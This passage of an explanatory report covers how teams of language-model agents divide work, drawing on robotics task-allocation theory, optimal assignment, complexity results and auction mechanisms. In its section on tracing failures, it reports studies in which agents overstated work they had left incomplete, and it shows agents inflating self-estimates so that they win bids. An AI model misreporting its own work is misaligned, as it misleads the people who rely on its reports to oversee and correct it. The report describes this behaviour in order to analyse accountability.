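# Predictability and accountability when AI agents divide work among themselves

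## What does it mean for AI agents to divide work among themselves?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, observing the results and choosing what to do next. A language-model agent makes those choices using a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant memories, reasons about both, plans, and acts through a tool such as a search engine or a command line. It then stores the result in memory and starts again. The choice of action may involve chance, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation.

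When several agents work on one job as a team, deciding which agent does which task is called task allocation. Roboticists have studied it for decades. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) frame it as the question "which robot should execute which task?" They define a task as a subgoal that the team needs for its overall goal and that a robot can achieve independently of the other subgoals. Allocation is centralized when one agent or person decides for everybody, and decentralized when the agents decide among themselves by bidding, negotiating or each choosing its own tasks.

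Teams of language-model agents already work this way. In early 2026 Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set 16 copies of its model Claude to write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions for a processor. No agent was in charge, Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Each usually picked the "next most obvious" problem and reserved it by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents tried to reserve the same problem, the version-control system forced the second to pick another. After nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

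Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also has a team mode, which is experimental and off by default. Its manual, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes a lead agent, teammates, a shared task list and a mailbox for messages. When the mode is on, Claude Code can form a team even if the user has not asked for one. More generally, some models delegate work without being asked. In the tests behind *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the prompts neither required nor prohibited helper agents. Claude Sonnet 5 started some in 61 of 100 runs, while Claude Opus 5 never did.

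### One job, divided three ways

In a small software job, three coding agents, A, B and C, must write a parser (a program that reads text and works out its structure), write tests for it, document the code and release the finished package. With four tasks and three agents, at least one agent has to do more than one task. The release also has to wait for the other three tasks, which fits poorly with the robotics definition because Gerkey and Matarić's analysis allows no ordering constraints among tasks. Claude Code blocks agents from claiming a task until the team has completed the tasks it depends on.

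In the centralized version, A leads. It reads the job, gives the parser to B and the tests to C, keeps the documentation and later tells C to make the release. The plan exists before the work starts, and A's messages show who decided it. But if A misjudges what C can do, the mistake affects the whole team. Current agents handle this arrangement fairly well. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble working with long-lived peers when there is no clear hierarchy.

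In the bidding version, each agent bids on each task, and the highest bid wins. The bid is a utility, an estimate of how much the team gains if that agent does that task. Gerkey and Matarić define utility as expected quality minus expected cost, on a common scale, and set it to zero if the agent cannot do the task or if the cost equals or exceeds the quality. Suppose agent A expects to write the parser with quality 20 at cost 8, and agent B with quality 15 at cost 5. A's utility is 12 and B's is 10, so A gets the parser. But if B overestimates its quality as 18, it bids 13 and wins, even though its work would be no better.

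*Agora* (2026) describes an auction in which each language-model agent bids roughly its confidence that it will succeed, minus a weighted penalty for the money and time the task would take. The system has to ask every eligible agent about every task, which for this small team means twelve questions before any coding starts.

In the version with free choice, there is no leader or bidding, and each agent picks its own tasks from a shared list. Agent A might write the parser today and the tests tomorrow, on an identical job. This is called an emergent division of labour, because it arises from the agents' own choices and not from a plan. Claude Code locks the task list so that two agents cannot claim the same task at once, but they can still edit the same file and, according to the manual, will then overwrite each other's work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins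 and colleagues, 2026) reports coding experiments in which teams that claimed their own tasks had a median of 19 test failures, against 4 for teams with preassigned tasks.

All three versions can use the same model, tools and tasks. They differ in their coordination protocol, the rules that set who sees what, who speaks when and how agents take or receive tasks. A protocol can also combine central control with free choice. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested one in which agents act in a fixed order but choose their own roles, each after seeing what earlier agents have finished.

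### Predicting, tracing and specifying

Now suppose that C releases the package and the parser crashes on the first empty file that a user gives it.

Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a team will do, and a team can be predictable at one level but not at another. A manager might know from past runs that the team delivers a working package nine times in ten and still not know which agent will write the parser. Gerkey and Matarić judged the exact behaviour of robot teams "difficult, if not impossible, to predict" when coordination emerges from the robots' interactions, without explicit negotiation or allocation. Their remark applies better to some teams of language-model agents than to others. Agents that bid or negotiate over tasks cooperate deliberately, which is the approach Gerkey and Matarić favoured. Carlini's 16 agents, which had no leader and no channel except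 the shared code and its lock files, are closer to the teams that worried them.

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a team's failure, such as this crash. It relies on the trace, the recorded sequence of the team's messages, tool calls and outputs. Here the trace might show that B wrote code that cannot handle empty input, that C wrote no test with an empty file, and that A looked over the tests and told C to go ahead. Any one of them could have prevented the crash. Attribution is harder in longer jobs because, as Qi and colleagues point out, a local error can pass from agent to agent over many rounds until the later failures hide the original one.

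A trace also contains many statements that agents make about their own work, and these are not always true. In the tests on overclaiming, Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable left 128 reviews incomplete and explicitly overstated what they had done in 87 of them. If C writes that its tests cover every case, the trace proves only that C wrote this, not that the tests exist. Claude Code's task list can instead understate the work done, since teammates sometimes finish a task and fail to mark it complete.

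The crash may also have no single faulty step behind it, because the problem lay in the agents' goals. B's goal was a parser that passed the tests, C's was tests that ran, and both succeeded. No agent's task covered the user with the empty file. Gerkey and Matarić use the economic term "externalities" for factors that matter when judging the whole system but are missing from the utility calculation, and they warn that the effects can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic". In Carlini's project, the agents would work on whatever the tests rewarded, so the tests had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini had to add stricter automatic checks to protect existing code.

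Attribution means finding what caused a failure. When Qi and colleagues write of "the responsible agent", they mean the agent whose step caused the failure, as an engineer might say a cracked bolt was responsible for a derailment. Accountability, by contrast, is an arrangement under which an identified person or organisation must explain a result and bear its consequences.

Identifying the agent at fault and having someone take responsibility can each happen without the other. The trace may show beyond doubt that agent C left out the decisive test, but C cannot compensate a user. Unless somebody has settled beforehand whether the developer, the employer or the supplier of the model is responsible for the team's work, the finding doesn't establish who should compensate the user. A company can also accept the blame for a broken package and refund its customers without ever learning which agent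 made the mistake.

In Claude Code, an approval can be recorded without anyone having reviewed the request. When a teammate needs permission for a risky action, the request goes to the human user, and no other agent can consent on the user's behalf, so a person makes the decision and can explain it. A teammate in planning mode sends its finished plan to the lead for approval, but the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without any review by the lead, so an investigator would find an approval in the trace but nobody who had evaluated the plan.

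### How language-model agents differ from robots

Researchers developed the theory of task allocation for physical robots, and some of its assumptions do not hold for language models.

Mieczkowski and colleagues compare language-model teams with networks of computers. They note that the agents communicate in natural language, while conventional systems use fixed, formally specified messages. Natural language is ambiguous. If B announces that it will "handle the parser", C may or may not conclude that B will also test it. Failures are also less obvious. When a computer in a network fails, it typically crashes or stops responding, but a language-model agent can deliver a working parser on schedule that reads the wrong file format.

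Roles are also much less fixed for language-model agents than for robots. A robot's utility for a task depends heavily on its equipment, so anyone who knows the equipment can guess that the robot with the laser range-finder will map the building. A language-model agent can change its specialization instantly, as Dochkina observes, and costs nothing extra while idle. C can be a tester now and a release manager one message later. That flexibility is useful, but it removes one of the more stable facts that could support a forecast. Changing roles can still take time. Carlini's agents, which started each session with no memory of the last, spent significant time finding their way around the project.

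The agents are also often copies of one model. All of Carlini's were, and Claude Code gives teammates the lead's model unless someone specifies another. Copies can be good at agreeing. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, simulated robots that had to reach different goals on a grid. The robots exchanged their rankings of the goals once. When two or more wanted the same goal, each asked its own copy of the model which robot should have it, and the copies could not confer. Copies of five of the seven models tested agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, but copies of the weakest model did so in only 60.6%.

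This similarity becomes a problem when agents need to work on different tasks. When Carlini's agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Utility doesn't help much in dividing the work here, because copies with the same tools and information should have about the same utility for every task.

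The last difference is that language models make larger and more systematic errors than robots when estimating their own performance. Gerkey and Matarić attributed robots' errors to sensor noise, general uncertainty and changes in the environment, and accepted them as a limit. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chance of solving each of 93 programming tasks before attempting it. The models solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Their cost estimates were further off. GPT-5.2 predicted that it would use about 2,900 tokens (the units of text in which models are billed) per task but used about 25,000.

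Agents' estimates were less accurate on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review finished code written by an agent with the same underlying model, as C would if it checked a copy's parser. Agents running Gemini 3 Pro gave the code an average 77% chance of being correct, but only 22% of it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the figures were 73% and 35%. The related model GPT-5.2 had underestimated itself on Fradkin and Krishnan's easier tasks, predicting 63% success and solving 81%, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would probably not correct the errors.

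When a team allocates work by bids, such errors determine which agent gets the job. When Fradkin and Krishnan turned the models' estimates into bids in a simulated auction, Gemini 3 Pro won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although the two had solved the same share of the tasks. Newer models are now in use, but they won't necessarily judge their own abilities better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that more capable models were often no better at predicting which tasks they could complete.

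## Which task allocation problems have good solutions?

Even if every agent knew exactly how well it would do each task, the team would still have to work out the best division of the work. A computer can do that in a fraction of a second in the simplest case, but in most other cases no known method finds the best allocation quickly for every large team.

By 2004 roboticists had built many allocation systems but had seldom analysed them. Gerkey and Matarić classified the problems instead of the systems, using three distinctions:

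- **Single-task or multi-task robots (ST or MT).** A single-task robot does at most one task at a time, while a multi-task robot can do several at once.
- **Single-robot or multi-robot tasks (SR or MR).** A single-robot task needs exactly one robot. A multi-robot task can need several, like a crate too heavy for one.
- **Instantaneous or time-extended assignment (IA or TA).** In instantaneous assignment, the team knows only enough to hand out tasks now. In time-extended assignment it knows more, such as the full list of tasks to come, and can plan ahead.

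The three distinctions give eight classes, each with a label such as ST-SR-IA. Roboticists still use the labels. *Local Solution Repair for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery* (2026), for example, classifies its problem as ST-SR-TA.

### One task for each agent

ST-SR-IA is the simplest class. Each agent takes one task, each task needs one agent, and the team decides once. The decision rests on a table with one utility for each pair of robot R and task T. In symbols, Gerkey and Matarić's definition of utility is:

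U(R,T) = Q(R,T) − C(R,T) if R can do T and Q(R,T) > C(R,T); otherwise U(R,T) = 0.

Q is the expected quality and C is the expected cost. The estimate can use any calculation, but it must be a single number.

Finding the best allocation from such a table is the optimal assignment problem, which operations researchers first studied as a matter of matching workers to jobs. Let x(i,j) be 1 if agent i gets task j and 0 if it does not, and let w(j) be the priority of task j. The problem is to choose the x values that maximize

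Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i,j) · U(i,j) · w(j)

subject to two constraints:

Σᵢ x(i,j) = 1 for every task j (each task gets one agent)

Σⱼ x(i,j) = 1 for every agent i (each agent gets one task)

The constraints require equal numbers of agents and tasks. If the numbers differ, dummy agents or dummy tasks with zero utility make up the difference.

Take the three coding agents from the earlier example and leave the release aside for the moment. Suppose that the tasks have equal priority and the utilities are as follows:

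| | Parser | Tests | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Agent B | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent C | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The best allocation gives the tests to A, the parser to B and the documentation to C, for a total of 11 + 10 + 5 = 26. A is the best at writing the parser, but its skill at testing is worth more to the team than its small lead over B on the parser. Starting from the highest number in the table would give A the parser, then C the tests and B the documentation, for a total of only 22.

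If three agents each take one of three tasks, there are only six possible allocations, so anyone can check them all. With ten of each there are 3.6 million, and with twenty there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The Hungarian method, which Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best allocation without listing them all. Its running time is O(mn²) for m robots and n tasks, so doubling both makes it take about eight times as long. Gerkey and Matarić used it to solve randomly generated problems on a 700 MHz Pentium III, a slow processor by today's standards. Problems with tens of robots took less than a millisecond, and those with 300 took less than a second.

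The speed matters because circumstances change. Gerkey's project page, *Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, points out that an assignment computed once is optimal only at the start and then degrades, so the team has to solve the problem repeatedly. Soccer robots typically reconsider their roles about ten times a second. Language-model agents probably could not keep up that pace because of the time it takes to calculate the utilities, which Gerkey and Matarić left out of their analysis. A robot can often estimate a utility from a distance reading. If a language-model agent has to read the task and think about it, a table for 300 agents and 300 tasks takes 90,000 such estimates, and the second spent on the Hungarian method is negligible by comparison.

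### What makes the other classes hard

The Hungarian method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for every problem in NP, the large class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. Strongly NP-hard problems remain NP-hard even when the numbers in them, such as task durations, are fairly small.

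Seven of the eight classes are strongly NP-hard. Gerkey and Matarić showed this by matching each class with a problem that mathematicians had already studied:

| Class | Matching problem | Best available approach in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| ST-SR-IA | Optimal assignment | Exact solution in polynomial time |
| ST-SR-TA | Scheduling on machines of differing speeds | Approximation, good for short schedules |
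| ST-MR-IA | Set partitioning | Heuristics, often good |
| ST-MR-TA | Scheduling of tasks that need several machines | Approximation of uncertain quality |
| MT-SR-IA | As ST-MR-IA, with robots and tasks swapped | As ST-MR-IA |
| MT-SR-TA | As ST-MR-TA, with robots and tasks swapped | As ST-MR-TA |
| MT-MR-IA | Set covering | Approximation, good if few groups are possible |
| MT-MR-TA | Scheduling of multi-machine tasks on multipurpose machines | None known |

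When there are more tasks than agents, the team also has to schedule them, choosing an order as well as an owner for each task. Four tasks can form ordered lists for three agents in 360 ways, and twenty tasks in about 5.6 × 10²⁰. Nobody has found a shortcut for scheduling comparable to the Hungarian method, which shows that a problem with many possibilities isn't necessarily hard. Suppose two equally fast agents must share a list of jobs and finish as early as possible. They can finish at the same moment, with no time wasted, if and only if the job lengths split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is a classic NP-hard problem called PARTITION, which Parker used in 1995 to show that a robot version of the scheduling problem is hard.

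Gerkey and Matarić suggest a compromise for ST-SR-TA. The team first finds the best assignment of one task to each agent, then gives each remaining task to the best agent available as agents become free. The fewer tasks remain after the first round, the closer the result comes to the best schedule.

Tasks that need several robots are also hard because the team has to form coalitions, and a coalition's utility is generally not the sum of its members' utilities. If a task needs a particular device, any group without that device has zero utility for it, however capable its members are. Ten robots can form 1,023 groups and twenty can form more than a million, each with its own utility to estimate. Airlines face a similar problem when they assign crews to flights, and their methods work well in practice. On mid-1990s workstations, some of these methods found high-quality solutions to problems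 with hundreds of rows and columns in at most tens of seconds.

If robots can also belong to several groups at once (MT-MR-IA), approximation works well only when there are few possible groups, which tends to be the case when robots have different skills or are far apart. When robots have the same skills and are in one place, Gerkey and Matarić expected the algorithms to run slowly and give poor solutions. Copies of one language model working in a shared code folder look much like this second case. For MT-MR-TA, Gerkey and Matarić knew of no approximation, though Miloradovic and Papadopoulos have since worked on a version with dependent tasks.

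This kind of hardness describes how the work grows with the size of the team in the worst case. It does not rule out finding an exact answer for a particular small team. A computer can check all 360 schedules for the coding job immediately if someone supplies the numbers.

### When tasks depend on one another

All eight classes require tasks to be independent. The tasks must have no required order, and an agent's utility for one cannot depend on who does the others. Gerkey and Matarić called this a strong assumption and gave examples that break it. A robot exploring a building needs less time or energy to visit a room if it is already next door, and a robot carrying goods moves more slowly if others have chosen the same road. A team could bundle dependent tasks into one large multi-robot task, but the difficulty would then lie in estimating how well each group would do the whole bundle.

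Nine years later, Korsah, Stentz and Dias (2013), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, found that the older scheme no longer sufficed, because realistic problems increasingly involved dependent tasks. They kept its three distinctions and added a fourth, the degree of dependence, which has four levels:

- **No dependencies.** This is the original assumption.
- **In-schedule dependencies.** An agent's utility for a task depends on what else that agent does. The agent that wrote the parser can probably document it more cheaply than an agent that has never seen the code.
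- **Cross-schedule dependencies.** An agent's utility for a task also depends on what other agents do, and when. C cannot release the package until A and B have finished.
- **Complex dependencies.** A task can be broken up in more than one way, and the dependencies change with the choice. The team might divide the parser by file format, or give one agent the code that splits text into symbols and another the code that works out their structure.

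*A Taxonomy for Task Allocation Problems with Temporal and Ordering Constraints* (Nunes, Manner and colleagues, 2016) builds on the time-extended classes by separating two kinds of constraint. Time windows fix when a task may start and must end, while synchronization and precedence constraints fix only the order of tasks or require some to start together. Constraints can be hard, so that no schedule may violate them, or soft, so that a violation incurs a penalty. The model can be deterministic or include probabilities, for example for travel times.

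Time windows are usually harder to handle than precedence constraints. In general, even deciding whether any schedule meets all the time windows is NP-complete. With precedence constraints alone, a valid order always exists unless the constraints form a cycle, although finding the best schedule can still be hard. Checking the timing is easier once the team has settled who does what and in which order, because it can then use a standard model called a simple temporal network to test in polynomial time whether the start and finish times are consistent.

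The coding example is ST-SR-TA because each agent does one task at a time, each task needs one agent, and there are more tasks than agents. The release has to wait for other agents' work, so the problem also has cross-schedule dependencies in Korsah and colleagues' scheme and a precedence constraint in Nunes and colleagues' scheme. If the customer needs the package by noon, the problem has a time window too. Nunes and colleagues warn that when schedules depend on each other, a disturbance to one robot can affect the robots that rely on it. If B is an hour late with the parser, C's release is also late, even though C has done nothing wrong.

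Small changes to the rules move the job to another class. If a second agent must approve the release, that task needs two agents (MR). An agent that can run several tasks at once is a multi-task robot (MT). If the team hands out only the parser, the tests and the documentation and leaves the release for later, the first round looks like ST-SR-IA, which has a fast exact solution. But this classification holds only if the three tasks are independent, which they aren't if the documentation has to describe the parser's final behavior.

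### Which results hold for language-model teams

Gerkey and Matarić expected their taxonomy to apply equally well to software agents, and its labels do. The hardness results also apply. A team that must also discover tasks and decide how to split them has a problem that is in general at least as hard as ordinary scheduling, which is a special case of it. Letting agents choose for themselves does not avoid this, since spreading the search over several agents does not make the best schedule easier to find.

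The exact solution carries over under narrower conditions, because the team needs a fixed list of tasks that are ready to start and do not affect one another, and utilities on a common scale. A shared task list that hides blocked tasks comes close to meeting the first condition, so a team could run the Hungarian method on whatever is ready. The result would be the best allocation for that round but might be a poor one for the whole job, for instance if it gave the agent best suited to the release a long task just before the release was due.

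Even then, the quality of the allocation depends on the accuracy of the utility estimates in the table. Gerkey and Matarić define "optimal" relative to the information available in the system, errors included. Some errors are harmless. If B overestimates its utility by 3 on every task, the total for each possible allocation rises by 3 and the best one stays the same. This works because every agent gets one task and the tasks have equal priority. In the bidding version of the coding job, the same overestimate won B the parser. Errors that vary from task to task can change which allocation comes out best. If B rates itself at 10 on the tests when its real utility is 5, the method puts A on the parser, B on the tests and C on the documentation. The total is 27 according to the table, but the team actually gets 22, when it could have had 26. Language models tend to make this second kind of error,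 since Kaddour and colleagues found their estimates less accurate on harder tasks. Time-extended schedules also depend on estimates of how long tasks take, and the poor cost estimates that Fradkin and Krishnan found suggest that such schedules would soon be out of date.

When the agents are identical copies of one model, every complete allocation should have the same total, so a fixed rule or a coin toss would work as well as the Hungarian method.

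The assumption that tasks are known in advance fits language-model teams poorly. The agents that wrote Carlini's compiler found many of their tasks as new bugs appeared. Robotics research covers some cases where tasks arrive one at a time. If agents can switch tasks, the team can solve the assignment problem again at each arrival. If they cannot, no method can guarantee more than a third of the utility that perfect foresight would bring. But this limit compares allocations of the same tasks. In software, a careless agent creates bugs that another has to fix, so today's allocation affects tomorrow's tasks. Even a team that allocates its bug fixes very well might have done better by giving the parser to an agent that wrote fewer bugs.

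Splitting tasks is an even bigger problem for the 2004 theory. The columns of a utility table must be set before any algorithm can run, and each way of dividing the parser produces a different table. A computer can quickly find the best allocation for any one table, but someone has to propose the tables, and the best division may not be among them. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (Aziz, Pal and colleagues, 2022) surveys later robotics work on tasks made up of subtasks, tasks discovered over time and robots with uncertain information about their own abilities. Such work cannot offer the combination of speed and certainty that the Hungarian method gives in the simplest class.

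Some robotic systems now use language models to divide up work. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes SMART-LLM, which uses a language model to divide a job into subtasks, match them to robots' skills and form teams where one robot isn't enough. With GPT-4 it succeeded 71% of the time, against 14% for allocation by fixed rules. In another system, COHERENT, robots report progress and failures to a central model that revises the assignments. It succeeded in 97.5% of simulated tasks, but in only 75% when the researchers removed the history of what the robots had done. This drop suggests that revising a plan can matter as much as making one. Both systems' results are good, but they are success rates on particular tests and put no limit on how badly an allocation might turn out on a new job.

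A system can also use a language model to split the work and an exact method to assign it. *RobotFleet* (2025), an open-source planning framework, can assign tasks in two ways. In one, a language model reads the task descriptions and the robots' capabilities and allocates the tasks. In the other, an integer program (an optimization problem with whole-number variables, like the assignment problem above) gives each task to one robot with the required capabilities and keeps the heaviest workload as small as possible. If no allocation meets the constraints, the system hands out tasks in rotation. The integer program uses a written list of what each robot can do, so a robot cannot win a task by overrating itself. But the list records only whether a robot can do a task, not how well, so for copies of one language model it would rule out almost no assignments.

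## How do auctions allocate tasks, and what do they guarantee?

An auction collects each agent's own estimate of how well it would do a task, which a list of capabilities does not include. Each agent needs to know only about itself, so auctions are attractive when no single agent or person has information about the whole team.

### The contract net protocol

The best-known early design is the contract net. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of computers, or nodes, that share work by making contracts with one another. For each task, one node is the manager, which monitors the work and processes the result, and another is the contractor, which does the work. These roles last only as long as the contract, and a node often manages one task while working on another. A contract goes through four steps:

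1. **Announcement.** The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions that bidders must meet, the information that it wants in a bid, and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Each idle node ranks the announcements it has received and bids on one of them. The bid describes the abilities that the manager asked about.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids as they arrive. It can award the contract as soon as it gets a satisfactory one, without waiting for the deadline.
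4. **Report.** The contractor sends back interim or final results. The manager can also end the contract early.

A contractor can split its task, announce the parts and become the manager of those smaller contracts. If a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again.

Both sides of the auction can choose whom to work with. In Smith's simulation of a network that tracked vehicle traffic, managers wanted sensors of several types spread across their area, while the sensor nodes wanted the nearest manager. Each could apply its own criteria because the messages contained positions and sensor types instead of a single score. Smith doubted that one number could express a task's importance, because that would require all nodes to agree on what makes a task important.

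Bids are binding, so a node that has bid on several tasks may win more than one and have to queue them. Smith accepted some delay in return for fewer messages. If no node bids, the manager can request an immediate reply from every node giving its reason, which may be that it is busy, is ineligible or ranks other tasks higher. The replies determine whether the manager should wait or relax its conditions.

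The protocol specifies the messages but leaves the method of choosing a winner to the user. It therefore can't guarantee a good allocation.

### MURDOCH

Gerkey and Matarić (2002), in *Sold!*, adapted the contract net for physical robots. In their system, MURDOCH, a bid is a single number. An auction has five steps:

1. An auctioneer, acting for a user or for a task already under way, announces a new task. The announcement goes only to free robots with the necessary equipment, such as a camera and a gripper.
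2. Each of these robots calculates its fitness using a formula in the announcement, such as its distance from the object to be collected.
3. The robots send their scores as bids.
4. After 1.5 seconds the auctioneer closes the auction and gives the best bidder a contract for a limited time.
5. The auctioneer monitors progress and keeps renewing the contract, and the winner acknowledges each renewal. If an acknowledgement fails to arrive or the work stalls, the auctioneer can give the task to another robot.

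The last step matters most when a robot misjudges its own condition. Gerkey and Matarić assumed that their robots were honest but might not detect their own partial failures. In one experiment, two robots pushed a large box towards a goal they could not see, while a third watched the box and auctioned pushing tasks that lasted three seconds each. The experimenters then cut the power to one pusher's motors. That robot could still communicate and still reported that it was fit to push, so the watcher had to detect the lack of progress and exclude it from later auctions.

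This safeguard works only if someone can measure progress. The watcher could measure the box's angle with a laser. Progress on a half-written parser is harder to assess, especially if the only reports come from the agent writing it.

Later designers kept the basic scheme. Kashid and Kumat (2024), in *Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System*, used it in a simulated lunar mine, where scouts auctioned digging jobs to excavators and excavators auctioned transport jobs to haulers. The nearest free robot won, and busy robots bid minus infinity. Kashid and Kumat also assumed the robots were honest.

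### Auctions in which agents collect several tasks

MURDOCH allocates each task as it arrives. If the team knows several tasks in advance, it can use a sequential single-item auction, which offers every unassigned task in each round. For each task, an agent bids the extra cost of adding that task to those the agent has already won. The agent with the lowest bid across all tasks wins only that task, and the next round begins.

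Suppose robot A is at kilometre 0 of a road and robot B is at kilometre 11. Between them, they must visit site X at kilometre 4 and site Y at kilometre 6. In the first round, A bids 4 for X and 6 for Y, while B bids 7 and 5, so A wins X with the lowest bid. In the second round, A bids 2 for Y because it will already be at X. B still bids 5, so A wins Y too, and the team travels 6 kilometres. If A had ignored its first win and bid 6 for Y again, B would have won Y and the team would have travelled 9 kilometres.

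But assigning both sites to A takes longer, because A has to drive 6 kilometres, whereas two robots working in parallel would finish after 5. A team that wants to finish early should therefore use a different bidding rule from a team that wants to save fuel. *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis et al., 2005) proves performance guarantees for this kind of problem under a variety of bidding rules and team objectives.

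The consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009, needs no auctioneer. The agents alternate between two phases:

- **Building lists.** Each agent adds tasks to an ordered list, or bundle, starting with the one that adds the most value. It can add a task only if its bid beats the highest bid it knows of for that task.
- **Reaching consensus.** Agents tell their neighbours the highest bid they know of for each task and who made it. An agent that has been outbid drops the task, along with every task it added later.

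When an agent loses a task, it also drops the later tasks on its list, because their value may have depended on the one it lost. Suppose B plans to write the parser and then document it. If A outbids B on the parser, B has to reconsider its bid for the documentation, since it won't know the code. The two phases repeat until no agent changes its list and all of them agree on the winners.

### What the proofs guarantee

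Suppose that agents A and B can take one task each, and that they value two tasks as follows:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 9 |
| Agent B | 9 | 1 |

If the team awards the highest bid first, A gets task 1 and B is left with task 2, for a total of 11. The best assignment gives task 2 to A and task 1 to B, for a total of 18. The bundle algorithm also reaches 11 if each list can hold only one task, because both agents start by claiming task 1 and B switches to task 2 after learning that A has bid 10. MURDOCH's result depends on which task arrives first. If task 1 does, the total is 11, but if task 2 does, A takes it and the total is 18.

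A greedy method awards the highest remaining bid at each step. For one-to-one assignment, it always achieves at least half of the best possible total, a result that Gerkey and Matarić take from a 1983 paper by Avis. Each greedy award blocks at most two pairs in the best assignment, one with the same agent and one with the same task. Neither pair can be worth more than the award, or the greedy method would have chosen it first, so the best total is at most twice the greedy total. The greedy total can be as low as half the best. For example, if A values both tasks at 10 and B values task 1 at 10 and task 2 at 0, giving task 1 to A yields 10 when 20 was possible.

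This guarantee holds only if all the tasks are known, no utility is negative and no agent's utility depends on the other assignments. Gerkey and Matarić thought greedy methods did much better than half on typical robot problems, but they had only anecdotal evidence.

An auction with prices can find the best assignment. Each agent asks for the task worth the most to it after subtracting the price, and a task's price rises while more than one agent wants it. In the example, both agents want task 1 when the prices are zero. Once task 1 costs 2, A would gain 8 from it but 9 from task 2, so A switches. B would gain 7 from task 1 and only 1 from task 2, so B stays. The agents now want different tasks, and the total value is 18. Linear programming theory shows that any such equilibrium is optimal. However, the auction can be slow, because smaller price steps require more rounds. For teams of fewer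 than about 200 robots, Gerkey and Matarić recommended collecting the utilities and solving the problem centrally.

When tasks arrive one at a time and agents can't switch, the guarantee for greedy assignment falls to a third of the value achievable with perfect foresight. Gerkey and Matarić cite a 1993 proof by Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs, but their summary leaves out a condition that the guarantee depends on. Without it, greedy assignment can do much worse. Suppose agent A values the first task at 1 and the second at 1,000, while agent B values both at 0. The greedy method gives A the first task, and because A can't switch to the second, the team gets 1 when it could have had 1,000.

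The guarantee holds if utilities behave like distances, so that no direct route is longer than a detour. For two agents and two tasks, this means that A's utility for task 2 cannot exceed the sum of the other three utilities:

a₂ ≤ a₁ + b₁ + b₂

If A wins task 1 on arrival, then a₁ ≥ b₁ and the team gets a₁ + b₂. The opposite assignment would have been worth b₁ + a₂. If a₂ ≤ a₁ + b₁ + b₂, that is at most a₁ + 2b₁ + b₂, and therefore at most 3a₁ + b₂, which is no more than three times what the team got. There is no obvious reason why utilities for writing software should satisfy this inequality, since an agent can be poor at one task and excellent at the next.

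Choi, Brunet and How proved that the bundle algorithm also guarantees at least half of the best total value when values have diminishing marginal gain. Under this condition, a task never becomes more valuable to an agent because the agent has already taken another. The parser and its documentation break the condition, because writing the parser makes an agent better at documenting it.

The guarantee is also weaker when the aim is to minimize total cost. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) tested the bundle algorithm on 4,000 simulated maps with 5 to 20 robots. The shortest possible total distance was a median of 81% to 84% of the distance the robots travelled, so the typical team travelled about a fifth further than necessary. When robots bid on groups of nearby tasks instead, the median rose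 to about 97%.

### False bids and payment rules

All these guarantees, like the Hungarian method's result, are relative to the stated values, so they do not limit how much real value the team can lose when bids are wrong.

If B's true value for task 1 is instead 0, an auction with honest bids gives task 1 to A and task 2 to B, for a total of 11, which is now the best possible. But if B bids 12 for task 1, B wins it and A takes task 2, so the team gets 0 + 9 = 9. The auction with prices produces the same assignment, because B's false bid makes it appear to be worth 12 + 9 = 21.

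A false bid can also improve the allocation by accident. In the original example, B's true value for task 1 was 9. If B had bid 12, the greedy method's total value would have risen from 11 to 18.

Gerkey and Matarić did not need to worry about lying, since they had programmed the robots and knew that none had a reason to lie. When agents belong to different owners or compete for rewards, a payment rule can make honesty the best strategy. The simplest is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose a task is worth 10 to A and 9 to B. If both bid honestly, A wins and pays 9. A would gain nothing by bidding more, and would lose a profitable task by bidding less than 9. If B bid 12 to win, it would pay 10 for a task worth only 9 to it.

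The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this idea to several tasks. The auctioneer finds the best assignment according to the bids and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose again that B's true value for task 1 is 0:

- **If B is honest,** it gets task 2, which it values at 1. A gets the same 10 that it would have got alone, so B pays nothing and gains 1.
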